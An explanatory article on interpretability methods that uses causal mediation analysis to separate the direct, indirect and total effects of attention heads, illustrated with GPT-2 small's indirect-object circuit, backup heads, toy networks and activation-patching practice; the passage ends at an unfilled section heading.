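# Direct, indirect and total effects in neural networks whose components respond to one another

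## Why altering one component changes what the others do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers often switch off or overwrite one part of a language model, run the model again and measure how much its output changes. To describe the part's role in that change, they borrow terms from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the effect a cause has through intermediate variables from the effect it has without them. Roughly, a part's total effect is the whole change that follows from altering it, its direct effect is the change due only to what the part itself sends to the output, and its indirect effect is the change that reaches the output through other parts. These effects can differ greatly in a language model because later parts take the results of earlier parts as input and respond when those results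 change.

A well-studied case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three of its attention heads, called name movers, are mainly responsible for writing that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, switched off all three. Beforehand, the score of "Mary" exceeded the score of "John" by 2.57 on average over prompts of this kind, and the three heads contributed 2.52 of that lead. Switching them off reduced their contribution to zero, but the lead fell only to 2.29. The contribution of eight other heads, which earlier work had documented as backups, rose from +0.57 to +1.68.

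The output of the three name mover heads accounts for nearly the whole lead, but removing these heads reduces the lead by only about a ninth. Both measurements are correct, and explaining the difference requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each of the model's 12 layers then reads the stream and adds something to it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the vector after layer *l* is

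*z*ˡ = *z*ˡ⁻¹ + *a*ˡ + *m*ˡ

where *a*ˡ is the output of the layer's attention part and *m*ˡ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

In GPT-2 small, the attention part is the sum of the outputs of 12 attention heads. A head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including that one, and how well they match determines how much attention each position gets. It then combines the value vectors from the positions it attends to, passes the result through a fixed matrix and adds the output to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result to the stream. Heads and MLP layers are the model's components, the parts that add their output to the residual stream.

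After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the vector, and an unembedding matrix converts it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. The lead in the knockout experiment is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the components wrote, the logit difference in any single run is also a sum. Write *w*ᵢ for what component *i* added at the last position, *u* for the direction in the stream that favours "Mary" over "John", and σ for the number by which the normalization divides. Then, apart from the starting encoding and some constant terms,

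logit difference = Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *u*) / σ

and each term is one component's contribution to the answer. The formula holds exactly for a given run. It gives no guarantee that the terms will be the same in the next one.

### The task and its circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the sentence about Mary and John as an instance of indirect object identification (IOI). Each prompt names two people, repeats one of them as the subject of the last clause, and stops where the other name belongs. Over 100,000 such prompts GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The task has remained a standard test case; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts that the model gets wrong, and gives an accuracy of 79.7%. (The two percentages need not conflict,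 since the 99.3% compares only the two names with each other.)

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, with both counts starting at zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do on an IOI prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it |
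| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
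| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but write against them |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Add little in the intact model; as a group they take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers in what they attend to and write, and head 9.7 writes against the answer.

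### Patching and ablation

Researchers alter a component by overwriting its activation, the vector it outputs during a run. In patching, they take the new value from another run. Usually one run uses a clean prompt, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and the other uses a corrupted prompt, in which the detail under study is changed or missing. In ablation, they aim to remove all of the component's information, so they replace the activation with zero, its mean over many prompts, or its value on an unrelated prompt.

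The measured effect of knocking out a component depends on what replaces its output. Wang and colleagues considered zero a poor choice because it is arbitrary and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They used each head's mean output over prompts with the same sentence but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. These means preserve the information that a head is outputting some name, but not which name. With them, knocking out the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 5%. Gong and colleagues used zeros and a narrower set of prompts, and the logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Each percentage depends on the replacement and prompts used, though both are small next to what those heads write. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), warns that the choice of replacement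 value significantly affects which components look influential.

Researchers don't have to guess at a neural network's causal structure, as they do in experiments in medicine or economics. Mueller and colleagues point out that a network's computation graph, which shows every connection between its operations, is by definition its complete causal graph. Interventions on it are equally well defined. In McGrath and colleagues' formulation, the researcher replaces the function that computes one activation with a constant and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

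### Where the missing 2.5 went

The table breaks the knockout down by contribution. The figures for the heads and the logit difference come from Gong and colleagues and are averages over four samples of 96 prompts. The row for everything else is the logit difference minus the heads' contributions.

| | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
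| 8 documented backups | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else (MLP layers, embeddings, constants) | +0.261 | +0.218 | −0.043 |
| Logit difference | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The eight backups, which are usually credited with the compensation, provided only about half of it. They restored 1.11 of the 2.52 that was lost. The remaining 133 heads restored slightly more, 1.17, as their combined contribution to the answer went from mildly negative to mildly positive. Part of that change probably comes from the two negative name movers. In their own version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues found that both heads' contributions became less negative after the name movers were removed, and that 10.7's even became positive.

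McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, removing a layer caused a total loss smaller than the layer's own contribution. They had expected the loss to be at least as large as the contribution, because removing a component also deprives later components of an input they may need. The result counts against an early explanation by Wang and colleagues, who suggested that this compensation comes from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network and so might reward redundancy. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated.

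### Modularity, and the level at which it holds

The knockout seems to violate an assumption that philosophers call modularity, which holds that an intervention on one mechanism leaves the other mechanisms intact. On an interventionist view of causation, "*X* causes *Y*" means, roughly, that *Y* would change under a suitable intervention on *X*. For that to be informative, the intervention should not tamper with the rest of the system. Hausman and Woodward named the principle modularity and based an argument on a version of it in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999) and again in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). The computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses the same idea by calling mechanisms autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that Pearl represents a system as a set of equations, one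 for each variable. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a constant, carry the new value into every other equation where the variable appears, and leave those equations as they stand.

Researchers disagree about whether real systems are modular. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many are not, giving a toaster as an example. The lever moves the rack, and because a bolt joins the two, nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster stays intact. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that an intervention overrides an equation without redesigning the mechanism behind it. For example, two falling objects obey the same law with the same gravitational constant, but a hand can stop one while the other keeps falling.

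A neural network's computation graph is modular by construction: changing one component's output does not change the functions that the other components compute from their inputs. For example, overwriting the output of head 9.9 changes some numbers in memory, but every other operation still runs with the same weights and instructions. This holds even in some newer models where several heads use the same keys and values. Each head still writes through its own slice of the output matrix, so removing a single head remains well defined, as Gong and colleagues note.

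Contributions are another matter. Suppose that head *j* computes *w*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ), where *r*ⱼ is the residual stream that it reads. Its contribution to the answer is then

*c*ⱼ = (*f*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ) · *u*) / σ

Ablating an earlier head changes *r*ⱼ, because the earlier head's output was part of that stream, and it changes σ, because σ depends on the whole final vector. It does not change *f*ⱼ or *u*. So *c*ⱼ can change even though head *j* itself has not been altered.

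In a toy network with two components, *A* outputs 1, *B* outputs 1 − *A*, and the answer is *A* + *B*. In the intact network, *B* contributes 0 and the answer is 1. If *A* is set to zero, *B* contributes 1, so the answer is still 1. *B* follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who looked only at its contributions would call it idle in the intact network and essential after the ablation.

The same thing happens in GPT-2 small, though less cleanly. Gong and colleagues report that backup head 10.6 contributes +0.07 in the intact model and +0.21 after the name movers are knocked out, even though its weights are unchanged. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third. All heads in a layer read the same stream, so nothing these two read depends on a name mover, and the knockout leaves their outputs unchanged. Any change in their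 contributions comes from the final normalization, which now divides by a different σ.

A role name based on a component's contribution depends on an unstated condition. "Negative name mover", for example, accurately describes head 10.7 only while the name movers are running. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the effect of one cause in a non-linear system depends on the values of the others, so a causal effect must be relative to a background. In a transformer, part of that background changes in response to the intervention.

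### Which reactions to allow

Using the same rule for every component can understate what some of them do. If all later heads are held at the values they had in the intact run, so that nothing can compensate, the name movers show an effect of about their full 2.52, which seems right for heads that write the answer. But the S-inhibition heads would look nearly idle, because they work by steering the attention of later heads. When Wang and colleagues looked for heads with a large direct influence on the logits, they found only a few, all in the final layers: the name movers and the negative name movers. Yet when they patched in the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from prompts that reversed the signals these heads carry, and let later components respond, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, giving "John" almost as large an advantage as "Mary" had had before.

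The opposite rule, letting every component respond, captures the effect of the S-inhibition heads and gives the name movers a value of 0.28. A researcher can also hold some later heads fixed and let others respond, for instance by letting the name movers respond to a change in the S-inhibition heads while keeping the backups at their old values. Each arrangement measures a different effect of the altered component, and the computation graph does not determine which effect to measure.

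## Stating which effect is meant

The figure for the name movers is 2.52 with later heads frozen and 0.28 with them free to respond, so calling either one simply "the effect" is incomplete. A complete statement includes what the researcher changed, what they changed it to, and which other parts of the network they left free to respond. Causal mediation analysis has a notation that makes all three explicit. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced several of its central definitions in 1992, and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) recast them for causal graphs and renamed some.

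### A run with a borrowed activation

A mediation analysis has a treatment (what the researcher changes), an outcome, and a mediator, which lies on some of the paths from the treatment to the outcome. Suppose the treatment is the model's input, the mediator is one attention head, and the outcome is the logit difference. Let *a* be the clean input, *a*′ the corrupted input, *M*(*a*) the head's output on the clean input, and *Y*(*a*) the logit difference on the clean input. *Y*(*a*, *m*) is the logit difference on the clean input when the researcher overwrites the head's output with *m*.

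Most of the definitions below use *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)), the score from a run on one input with an activation taken from another. To compute it, the researcher saves, or caches, the head's output on the corrupted input, patches it into a run on the clean input, and lets everything after the head compute as usual. Overwriting an activation with its own value changes nothing, so *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) equals *Y*(*a*).

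Statisticians call this a nested counterfactual, and it is hard to measure in medicine. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, illustrate it with a trial of an anti-smoking programme that lowers the risk of a heart attack, partly by preventing high blood pressure. Measuring how much of the benefit bypasses blood pressure requires knowing how a smoker would fare after quitting if their blood pressure were what it would have been had they kept smoking. Nobody is ever in that state. Pearl explains that an experimenter would have to test the same patients both with and without treatment, but a treated patient can no longer serve as an untreated one.

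Epidemiologists estimate averages from different people, which requires an assumption about how outcomes under one treatment relate to mediator values under another. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, no randomized experiment could test the assumption that Pearl's estimate requires, even in principle. Study design can sometimes avoid the problem for a group. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, mention the placebo trial, where everyone receives identical-looking tablets so that the psychological effect of believing oneself treated is the same in both groups.

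Networks avoid this difficulty because a run does not change the weights, so a researcher can run both inputs, save every activation and combine them freely. McGrath and colleagues note that the situation is almost the reverse of ordinary causal analysis, because researchers can read all the variables at once and carry out long chains of interventions quickly, but often do not know what the variables mean. The combined state may also be one the model would never reach by itself. In a patched run, for example, most of the network processes a sentence about Mary and John while one head supplies output computed from a sentence about other people, and perhaps no prompt would produce that combination.

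The notation also requires a second input, *a*′. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that when researchers replace a head's output with its mean over many prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, they insert a value that no input produces. No input can then serve as *a*′. The total effect of altering the head is still well defined, but some of the quantities in the next table are not.

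### The definitions

Each effect in this table is a change due to the input, calculated as the difference between two runs. The head *M* is the mediator.

| Effect | Formula | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*′) | Clean input against corrupted input |
| Controlled direct effect at *m* | *Y*(*a*, *m*) − *Y*(*a*′, *m*) | Clean against corrupted input, with the head at a chosen value *m* in both |
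| Natural direct effect | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) − *Y*(*a*′) | Clean against corrupted input, with the head at its corrupted value in both |
| Pure indirect effect | *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′) | Corrupted input, with and without the head's clean value |
| Total indirect effect | *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) | Clean input, without and with the head's corrupted value |

In interpretability research, denoising means restoring one clean activation to a corrupted run, and it measures the pure indirect effect. Noising means putting one corrupted activation into a clean run, and it measures the total indirect effect.

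If one adds the natural direct effect to the total indirect effect, *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) cancels and what remains is the total effect. That identity holds in any network, however non-linear. The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect have no such guarantee. Their sum misses the total effect by the interaction:

interaction = total indirect effect − pure indirect effect = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) + *Y*(*a*′)

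The interaction is how much the head's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the corrupted input. It is positive when the head's effect is larger in the clean context and negative when the effect is smaller there.

The table has no controlled indirect effect, and Pearl explains why. Fixing every variable on the indirect routes isolates the direct route. But the direct route has no intermediate variable to fix, so holding variables constant cannot block it and leave only the indirect routes. Isolating an indirect effect requires sending one value of the treatment down the direct route and another down the indirect routes. Pearl's definition does this by leaving the treatment at its old value and giving the mediator the value it would have had under the new one.

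### Two small networks

Two toy networks show how much these quantities can differ. In both, the input *x* is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and a component *A* outputs 4*x*.

The network "Backup" has a second component, *B* = max(0, 3*x* − *A*), which supplies whatever part of 3*x* is missing from *A*'s output and never goes below zero. The score is *Y* = *A* + *B*. These are the runs a researcher might do:

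| Run | *A*'s write to the output | *B* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrupted input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean input, *A* set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Clean input, *A* set to 0, *B* frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean input, only *B* receives *A* = 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Corrupted input, *A* set to 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

On the clean input, setting *A* to 0 with *B* frozen lowers the score from 4 to 0, so *A*'s direct effect is 4. When *B* can respond, the score falls only to 3, so the total effect is 1. To get the indirect effect, the researcher records *B*'s output in the run where *A* is 0 and pastes it into an otherwise unchanged clean run. The score rises to 7, so the indirect effect is 4 − 7 = −3. It is negative because *B*'s response raised the score.

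Now let the input be the treatment and *A* the mediator. Putting *A*'s clean value into the corrupted run raises the score from 0 to 4, so the pure indirect effect is 4. Putting its corrupted value into the clean run lowers the score from 4 to 3, so the total indirect effect is 1. The interaction is 1 − 4 = −3.

The interaction equals *A*'s indirect effect partly by luck. *A*'s indirect effect measures how *B* reacts on the clean input, while the interaction compares what *A* does on the two inputs. They agree here because *B* doesn't react to *A* on the corrupted input. Compensation need not appear as interaction. Without the floor, *B* = 3*x* − *A*, and *B* completely cancels any change in *A* on either input. *A*'s indirect effect is then −4, but its total effect and the interaction are both 0, because *A* makes no overall difference on either input.

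In the other network, "Gate", a component *G* = *x* multiplies *A*'s output, so *Y* = *A* × *G*. On the clean input the score is 4 × 1 = 4, and setting *A* to 0 lowers it to 0, so the total indirect effect through *A* is 4. On the corrupted input *G* is 0, so restoring *A* to 4 gives 4 × 0 = 0. The pure indirect effect is therefore 0, and all of the total indirect effect is interaction.

| | Backup | Gate |
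|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the input | 4 | 4 |
| Natural direct effect, avoiding *A* | 3 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect, through *A* | 4 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect, through *A* | 1 | 4 |
| Interaction | −3 | 4 |

In both networks, *A* outputs 4 on the clean input and the score is 4. A researcher who only did noising would judge *A* minor in Backup and indispensable in Gate, and one who only did denoising would conclude the opposite. The two effects can differ just as sharply in real heads. For name mover 9.9, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a pure indirect effect of 2.58 and a total indirect effect of 0.29.

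Gate also shows why it matters what value a component is frozen at. *A*'s effect on the score is 4 with *G* at 1 and 0 with *G* at 0, even though *G* doesn't respond to *A* and so doesn't mediate *A*'s effect. Didelez and colleagues observe that controlled direct effects vary with the frozen value whenever the treatment and the frozen variable interact, and they advise against defining an indirect effect as the total effect minus a controlled direct effect. In Gate, with *G* frozen at 0, that subtraction would give *A* an "indirect effect" of 4 through *G*, even though *A* cannot influence *G*.

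### Whether the input or the head is the treatment

The run "clean input, *A* set to 0" measures the total indirect effect through *A* when the input is the treatment, and *A*'s total effect when *A* is the treatment. Both effects are 1 in Backup because they come from the same subtraction.

Both conventions are in use. Vig and colleagues, who brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020, treated an edit to the text as the treatment and neurons or attention heads as mediators. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) did the same in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*. They gave models pairs of sentences such as "Mia and Lin laughed" and "Mia laughed", where the first guarantees the second. The treatment was swapping in a predicate like "pushed a rock", which two people may do together or separately. The outcome was the model's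 odds of denying that the second sentence followed, and the mediators were its neurons. By patching a neuron, they measured an indirect effect of the swap.

McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, made the ablated layer the treatment and treated the components after it as the mediators. For them, ablating a layer and letting the rest of the model run gives a total effect. (They also subtract in the other order, after minus before, so that a loss has a negative sign.)

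The other terms are even easier to confuse. The input's natural direct effect in Backup is 3 and concerns the route that avoids *A*. *A*'s direct effect is 4 and concerns the route from *A* straight to the output. The indirect effect *through* *A* is 4 or 1, depending on the version, while the indirect effect *of* *A* is −3. The preposition is a good guide to the head's role, which is treatment in an effect *of* the head and mediator in an effect *through* it.

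Each convention suits a different question. With the input as the treatment, the researcher learns which components carry a particular difference between two prompts, such as which name occurred twice, but not how a head's influence reaches the output. Researchers who take the head as the treatment can separate what it writes to the output from what it makes other components do. McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the final token position can directly affect the next-token logits, because information from any other position has to pass through at least one attention head. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads write at the position of the second "John", so their direct effect on the answer is zero, however important they are.

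When the head is the treatment, the direct and indirect effects also come closer to adding up to the total effect. In Backup, 4 and −3 add up to the total effect of 1 because the score is a sum. A transformer's logits are also a sum of component outputs, apart from the final normalization, so a head's direct effect and its indirect effect through all later components nearly add up to its total effect. The interaction between the input and the head can still be large in the same model.

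### Two quantities called "natural"

Pearl's natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the mediator takes its new value while the treatment stays at the reference value. If the corrupted input is the reference, this effect is *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′), which is the pure indirect effect. Robins and Greenland had used "pure" for the corresponding direct effect, and Richardson and Rotnitzky record that Pearl kept their definition but renamed it "natural". "Natural direct effect" and "pure direct effect" are therefore synonyms, and one might expect "natural indirect effect" and "pure indirect effect" to be synonyms too.

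Some interpretability papers use "natural indirect effect" (NIE) to mean the total indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it as *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) and state in a footnote that Pearl's definition differs. They follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele because, they say, noising is the more common experiment in practice. Ban and colleagues also use the total effect, and say that Vig and colleagues had used the pure one. The NIE reported for component *A* could therefore be 4 or 1 in Backup, and 0 or 4 in Gate, depending on the definition.

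Ban and colleagues chose the total version of the indirect effect so that the direct and indirect effects would always add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues had paired the pure direct effect with the pure indirect effect, and that sum is guaranteed to match the total only in a linear model. In Backup the sum is 3 + 4 = 7 and in Gate it is 0 + 0 = 0, although the total effect is 4 in each. Ban and colleagues measured effects as logarithms of odds ratios, but the terms cancel as they do for differences. In one of their models, the predicate swap had an average total effect of 0.856, and the indirect effect through a single neuron was 0.674. Subtracting gives a direct effect of about 0.18 for the swap along all routes that avoid this neuron, which is valid because 0.674 is a total indirect effect rather than a pure one.

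Adding up to the total effect is a reason to prefer one pairing of direct and indirect effects, but it doesn't make the total indirect effect a better measure of what the head does. In Backup, the model loses 1 without *A*, and *A* can supply 4 when nothing else is supplying it, and a researcher might want either number.

The disagreement over the name depends partly on which run one starts from. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, and that the same holds with "direct" and "indirect" swapped. The total indirect effect of going from corrupted to clean is therefore Pearl's natural indirect effect of going from clean to corrupted, with the sign flipped. So someone who takes the clean run as the reference, and thinks of noising as damaging it, can correctly use Pearl's name for the noising result.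 Stating which input the model ran on and where the patched value came from removes the ambiguity left by the name.

### One prompt and many

A direct effect requires holding the mediators fixed, and they can be held at more than one value. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. If aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, the treatment does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If the patient gets aspirin in both conditions, the treatment works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. This example is a Gate, with aspirin in the place of *G*.

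For a single prompt, the natural direct effect is one of the controlled direct effects. Write *u* for the prompt pair, meaning a clean prompt and its corrupted partner. Then

*Y*ᵤ(*a*, *M*ᵤ(*a*′)) − *Y*ᵤ(*a*′, *M*ᵤ(*a*′))

is the natural direct effect, and it is also the controlled direct effect at *m* = *M*ᵤ(*a*′), the mediator value that this pair itself supplies. The same is true with a head as the treatment and the clean run as the reference: freezing all later components at their clean values gives a natural direct effect and, on that one prompt, a controlled one.

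Natural and controlled direct effects can differ when the researcher averages over prompts, because a natural effect uses each prompt's own mediator value and a controlled one imposes the same value on all of them. Suppose that *A* outputs 4 on every prompt in a set, and that *G* is 1 on three-quarters of the prompts and 0 on the rest. With *G* at each prompt's own value, the average direct effect of *A* is 3. Setting *G* to 1 on every prompt makes the average 4, and setting it to 0 makes the average 0. Imposing the mean of *G*, 0.75, also gives 3, because the score is proportional to *G*. If the gate instead opened fully when *G* was above 0.9 and stayed shut below that, the average with natural values would still be 3, but with the mean imposed, *A* would have no effect on any prompt.

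In a linear model the choice makes no difference, and Richardson and Rotnitzky suggest that this is why the older literature on linear equations never drew the distinction. The last step of a transformer is nearly linear. A head's output is added directly to the sum that becomes the logits, so the frozen values of the later components affect the head's direct effect only through the normalization. The choice can matter more when the researcher freezes some later components and lets others respond, because a responding component may combine the altered head's output non-linearly with a frozen component's output.

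The right value depends on the purpose. Pearl cites a US court's test for discrimination in hiring, which is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been equal. Applying this test means keeping each applicant's own qualifications, so it requires a natural effect. Someone deciding whether to give all patients aspirin during a treatment wants the controlled effect at that dose. In a network, the natural effect is what a head adds when the model runs normally. The controlled effect is what the head would add under a condition the researcher sets. It is useful for testing whether *A* can matter at all, but that condition may not occur on any prompt in the set.

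There are two further ways to hold a mediator constant. Didelez and colleagues define a standardized direct effect, in which the mediator is drawn at random from the same distribution under both treatments. Fixing the mediator at a single value is an extreme case. Drawing it from the distribution that the reference condition produces gives the natural direct effect, without any claim about what an individual would have done under another treatment. The second way is to include only individuals whose mediator the treatment wouldn't change. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that this effect is undefined when the treatment changes everyone's mediator, which can easily happen with continuous variables. Activations are continuous, and altering a head will usually shift every later head at least slightly, so this definition would leave few prompts to study.

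### Direct causes, net effects and component effects

The philosopher James Woodward calls *X* a direct cause of *Y*, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while other interventions hold every remaining variable in the set at some value. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, distinguishes this yes-or-no notion from a direct effect, which is a quantity, and adds that a direct effect implies a direct cause but not the reverse. In Gate, for example, *A* is a direct cause of the score *Y* because changing *A* changes *Y* at some value of *G*, but the direct effect is zero when *G* is 0.

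Whether a variable in a network is a direct cause depends on which other variables are in the set. In Backup, if the set contains only the input, *A* and the score, the input is a direct cause of the score, because with *A* set to 0 the score still goes from 0 to 3 when *x* goes from 0 to 1. If the set also contains *B*, the input is no longer a direct cause, even though the network is the same, because *A* and *B* together fix the score. A researcher who treats whole layers as components, as McGrath and colleagues did, uses a different set from one who treats heads as components, and an effect that is direct in one set may be mediated in the other.

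Hitchcock (2001), in *A Tale of Two Effects*, distinguishes a cause's net effect, which is its overall influence, from its component effects along particular routes. In the standard example, from Germund Hesslow, contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis through a chemical they produce in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, consider the case where the two routes cancel exactly, so that taking the pill doesn't change the probability of thrombosis even though it affects thrombosis in two ways. In Backup, *A* has component effects of 4 and −3 and a net effect of 1. Path patching can also measure the effect along a longer route through chosen intermediate heads.

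A component effect is how much the outcome would change if the change in the cause travelled along one route alone. Philosophers took some time to agree on a definition. A component effect can be mistaken for an effect in a subpopulation, so that the pill harms some women and protects others, and the net effect is the average. Nancy Cartwright more carefully proposed holding pregnancy fixed only for women in whom the pill had not itself prevented a pregnancy. Ellery Eells replied that one should never hold intermediate variables fixed, and denied that the pill had both effects in any population. According to Weinberger, Cartwright viewed the net effect as an average over populations, and Eells rejected component effects by denying that it is such an average. Weinberger argues that component effects do not depend on averaging over populations, and both routes can operate in the same woman.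 The toy network Backup has its effects of 4 and −3 on a single input, so there is nothing to average over. A small average total effect in a language model may come from opposing routes on each prompt or from prompts with opposite effects, and the average alone does not show which.

Pearl argues for caring about the pill's direct effect in particular because it reflects a stable biological relationship, and so carries over from one population to another. The total effect varies with marital status and anything else that affects a woman's chances of becoming pregnant. The argument works for Backup, where removing *B* from the network raises *A*'s total effect from 1 to 4 but leaves its direct effect at 4. It fails for Gate, where *A*'s direct effect is 4 on inputs that open the gate and 0 on the others. How well a head's direct effect carries over from one set of prompts to another depends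 on whether anything else in the network gates what the head writes, and on whether the head still writes the same thing.

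## Measuring a component's total effect by patching

The total effect is the easiest of these quantities to measure because the researcher freezes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure along these lines:

1. Choose a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and a score, such as the logit difference.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
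3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's output, at one or more token positions, with its value from the corrupted run.
4. Recompute everything after that component, and subtract the new score from the clean one.
5. Repeat for every component of interest, and average over many prompt pairs.

This is noising, and denoising can rank the components differently. The result also depends on choices at almost every step. Much of the evidence about these choices comes from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which compares the options on several tasks. The paper tests only denoising, so the effects it reports are gains in a corrupted run, and its advice may not always apply to noising.

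### Choosing the prompts and the score

The corrupted prompt determines what patching can find, because patching a component has no effect if its output is the same on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that carry information about the landmark, while using an Italian version of the original sentence locates those that carry information about the language. Setting a component to zero would disturb the answer if the component carried either kind of information, or just the fact that the sentence is about a place.

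For the sentence about Mary and John, in which the clean names run "Mary and John … John", their suggestions come to this:

| Corrupted names | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer, and its place in the sentence | Components that track either one |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer, but not its place | Components that track which name it is |
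| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that depend on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | All components relevant to the task |

Zhang and Nanda found that this choice affects how many of the name movers patching detects. They patched every head in GPT-2 small, averaged over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced only the second "John" with "Mary", they detected one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, nearly every variant of the method detected all three. They argue that the two corruptions trace different information, and that changing the names themselves locates where the model processes them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model and broad ones for checking a proposed circuit.

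When a prompt has no natural counterpart with the same number of tokens, researchers can corrupt it by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, as Meng and colleagues did in a 2022 study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated that experiment with real replacement words, and the peak in the middle layers shrank to between a fifth and a half of its height. They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that no real sentence would. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the lost logit difference, compared with all of it after a real name swap. This is good evidence against using noise on this task, though Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the earlier results on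 factual recall were illusory.

The score also needs to be chosen carefully. The probability of the right answer is easy to understand, but it can't fall below zero. In the name-swap experiment, the corrupted prompt gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 cutoff. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither negative name mover was detectable, although both still stood out in the logit difference. Noising could have the opposite problem, because a probability already near 1 has little room to rise when a negative head is removed.

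The logit difference has no upper or lower limit. It also doesn't change when a component raises the scores of all names equally, which is usually what the researcher wants. But the researcher has to choose which wrong answer to compare with the right one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that this choice may be arbitrary when a sentence has several plausible endings, and used the log probability of the right answer instead.

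### Replacing the component

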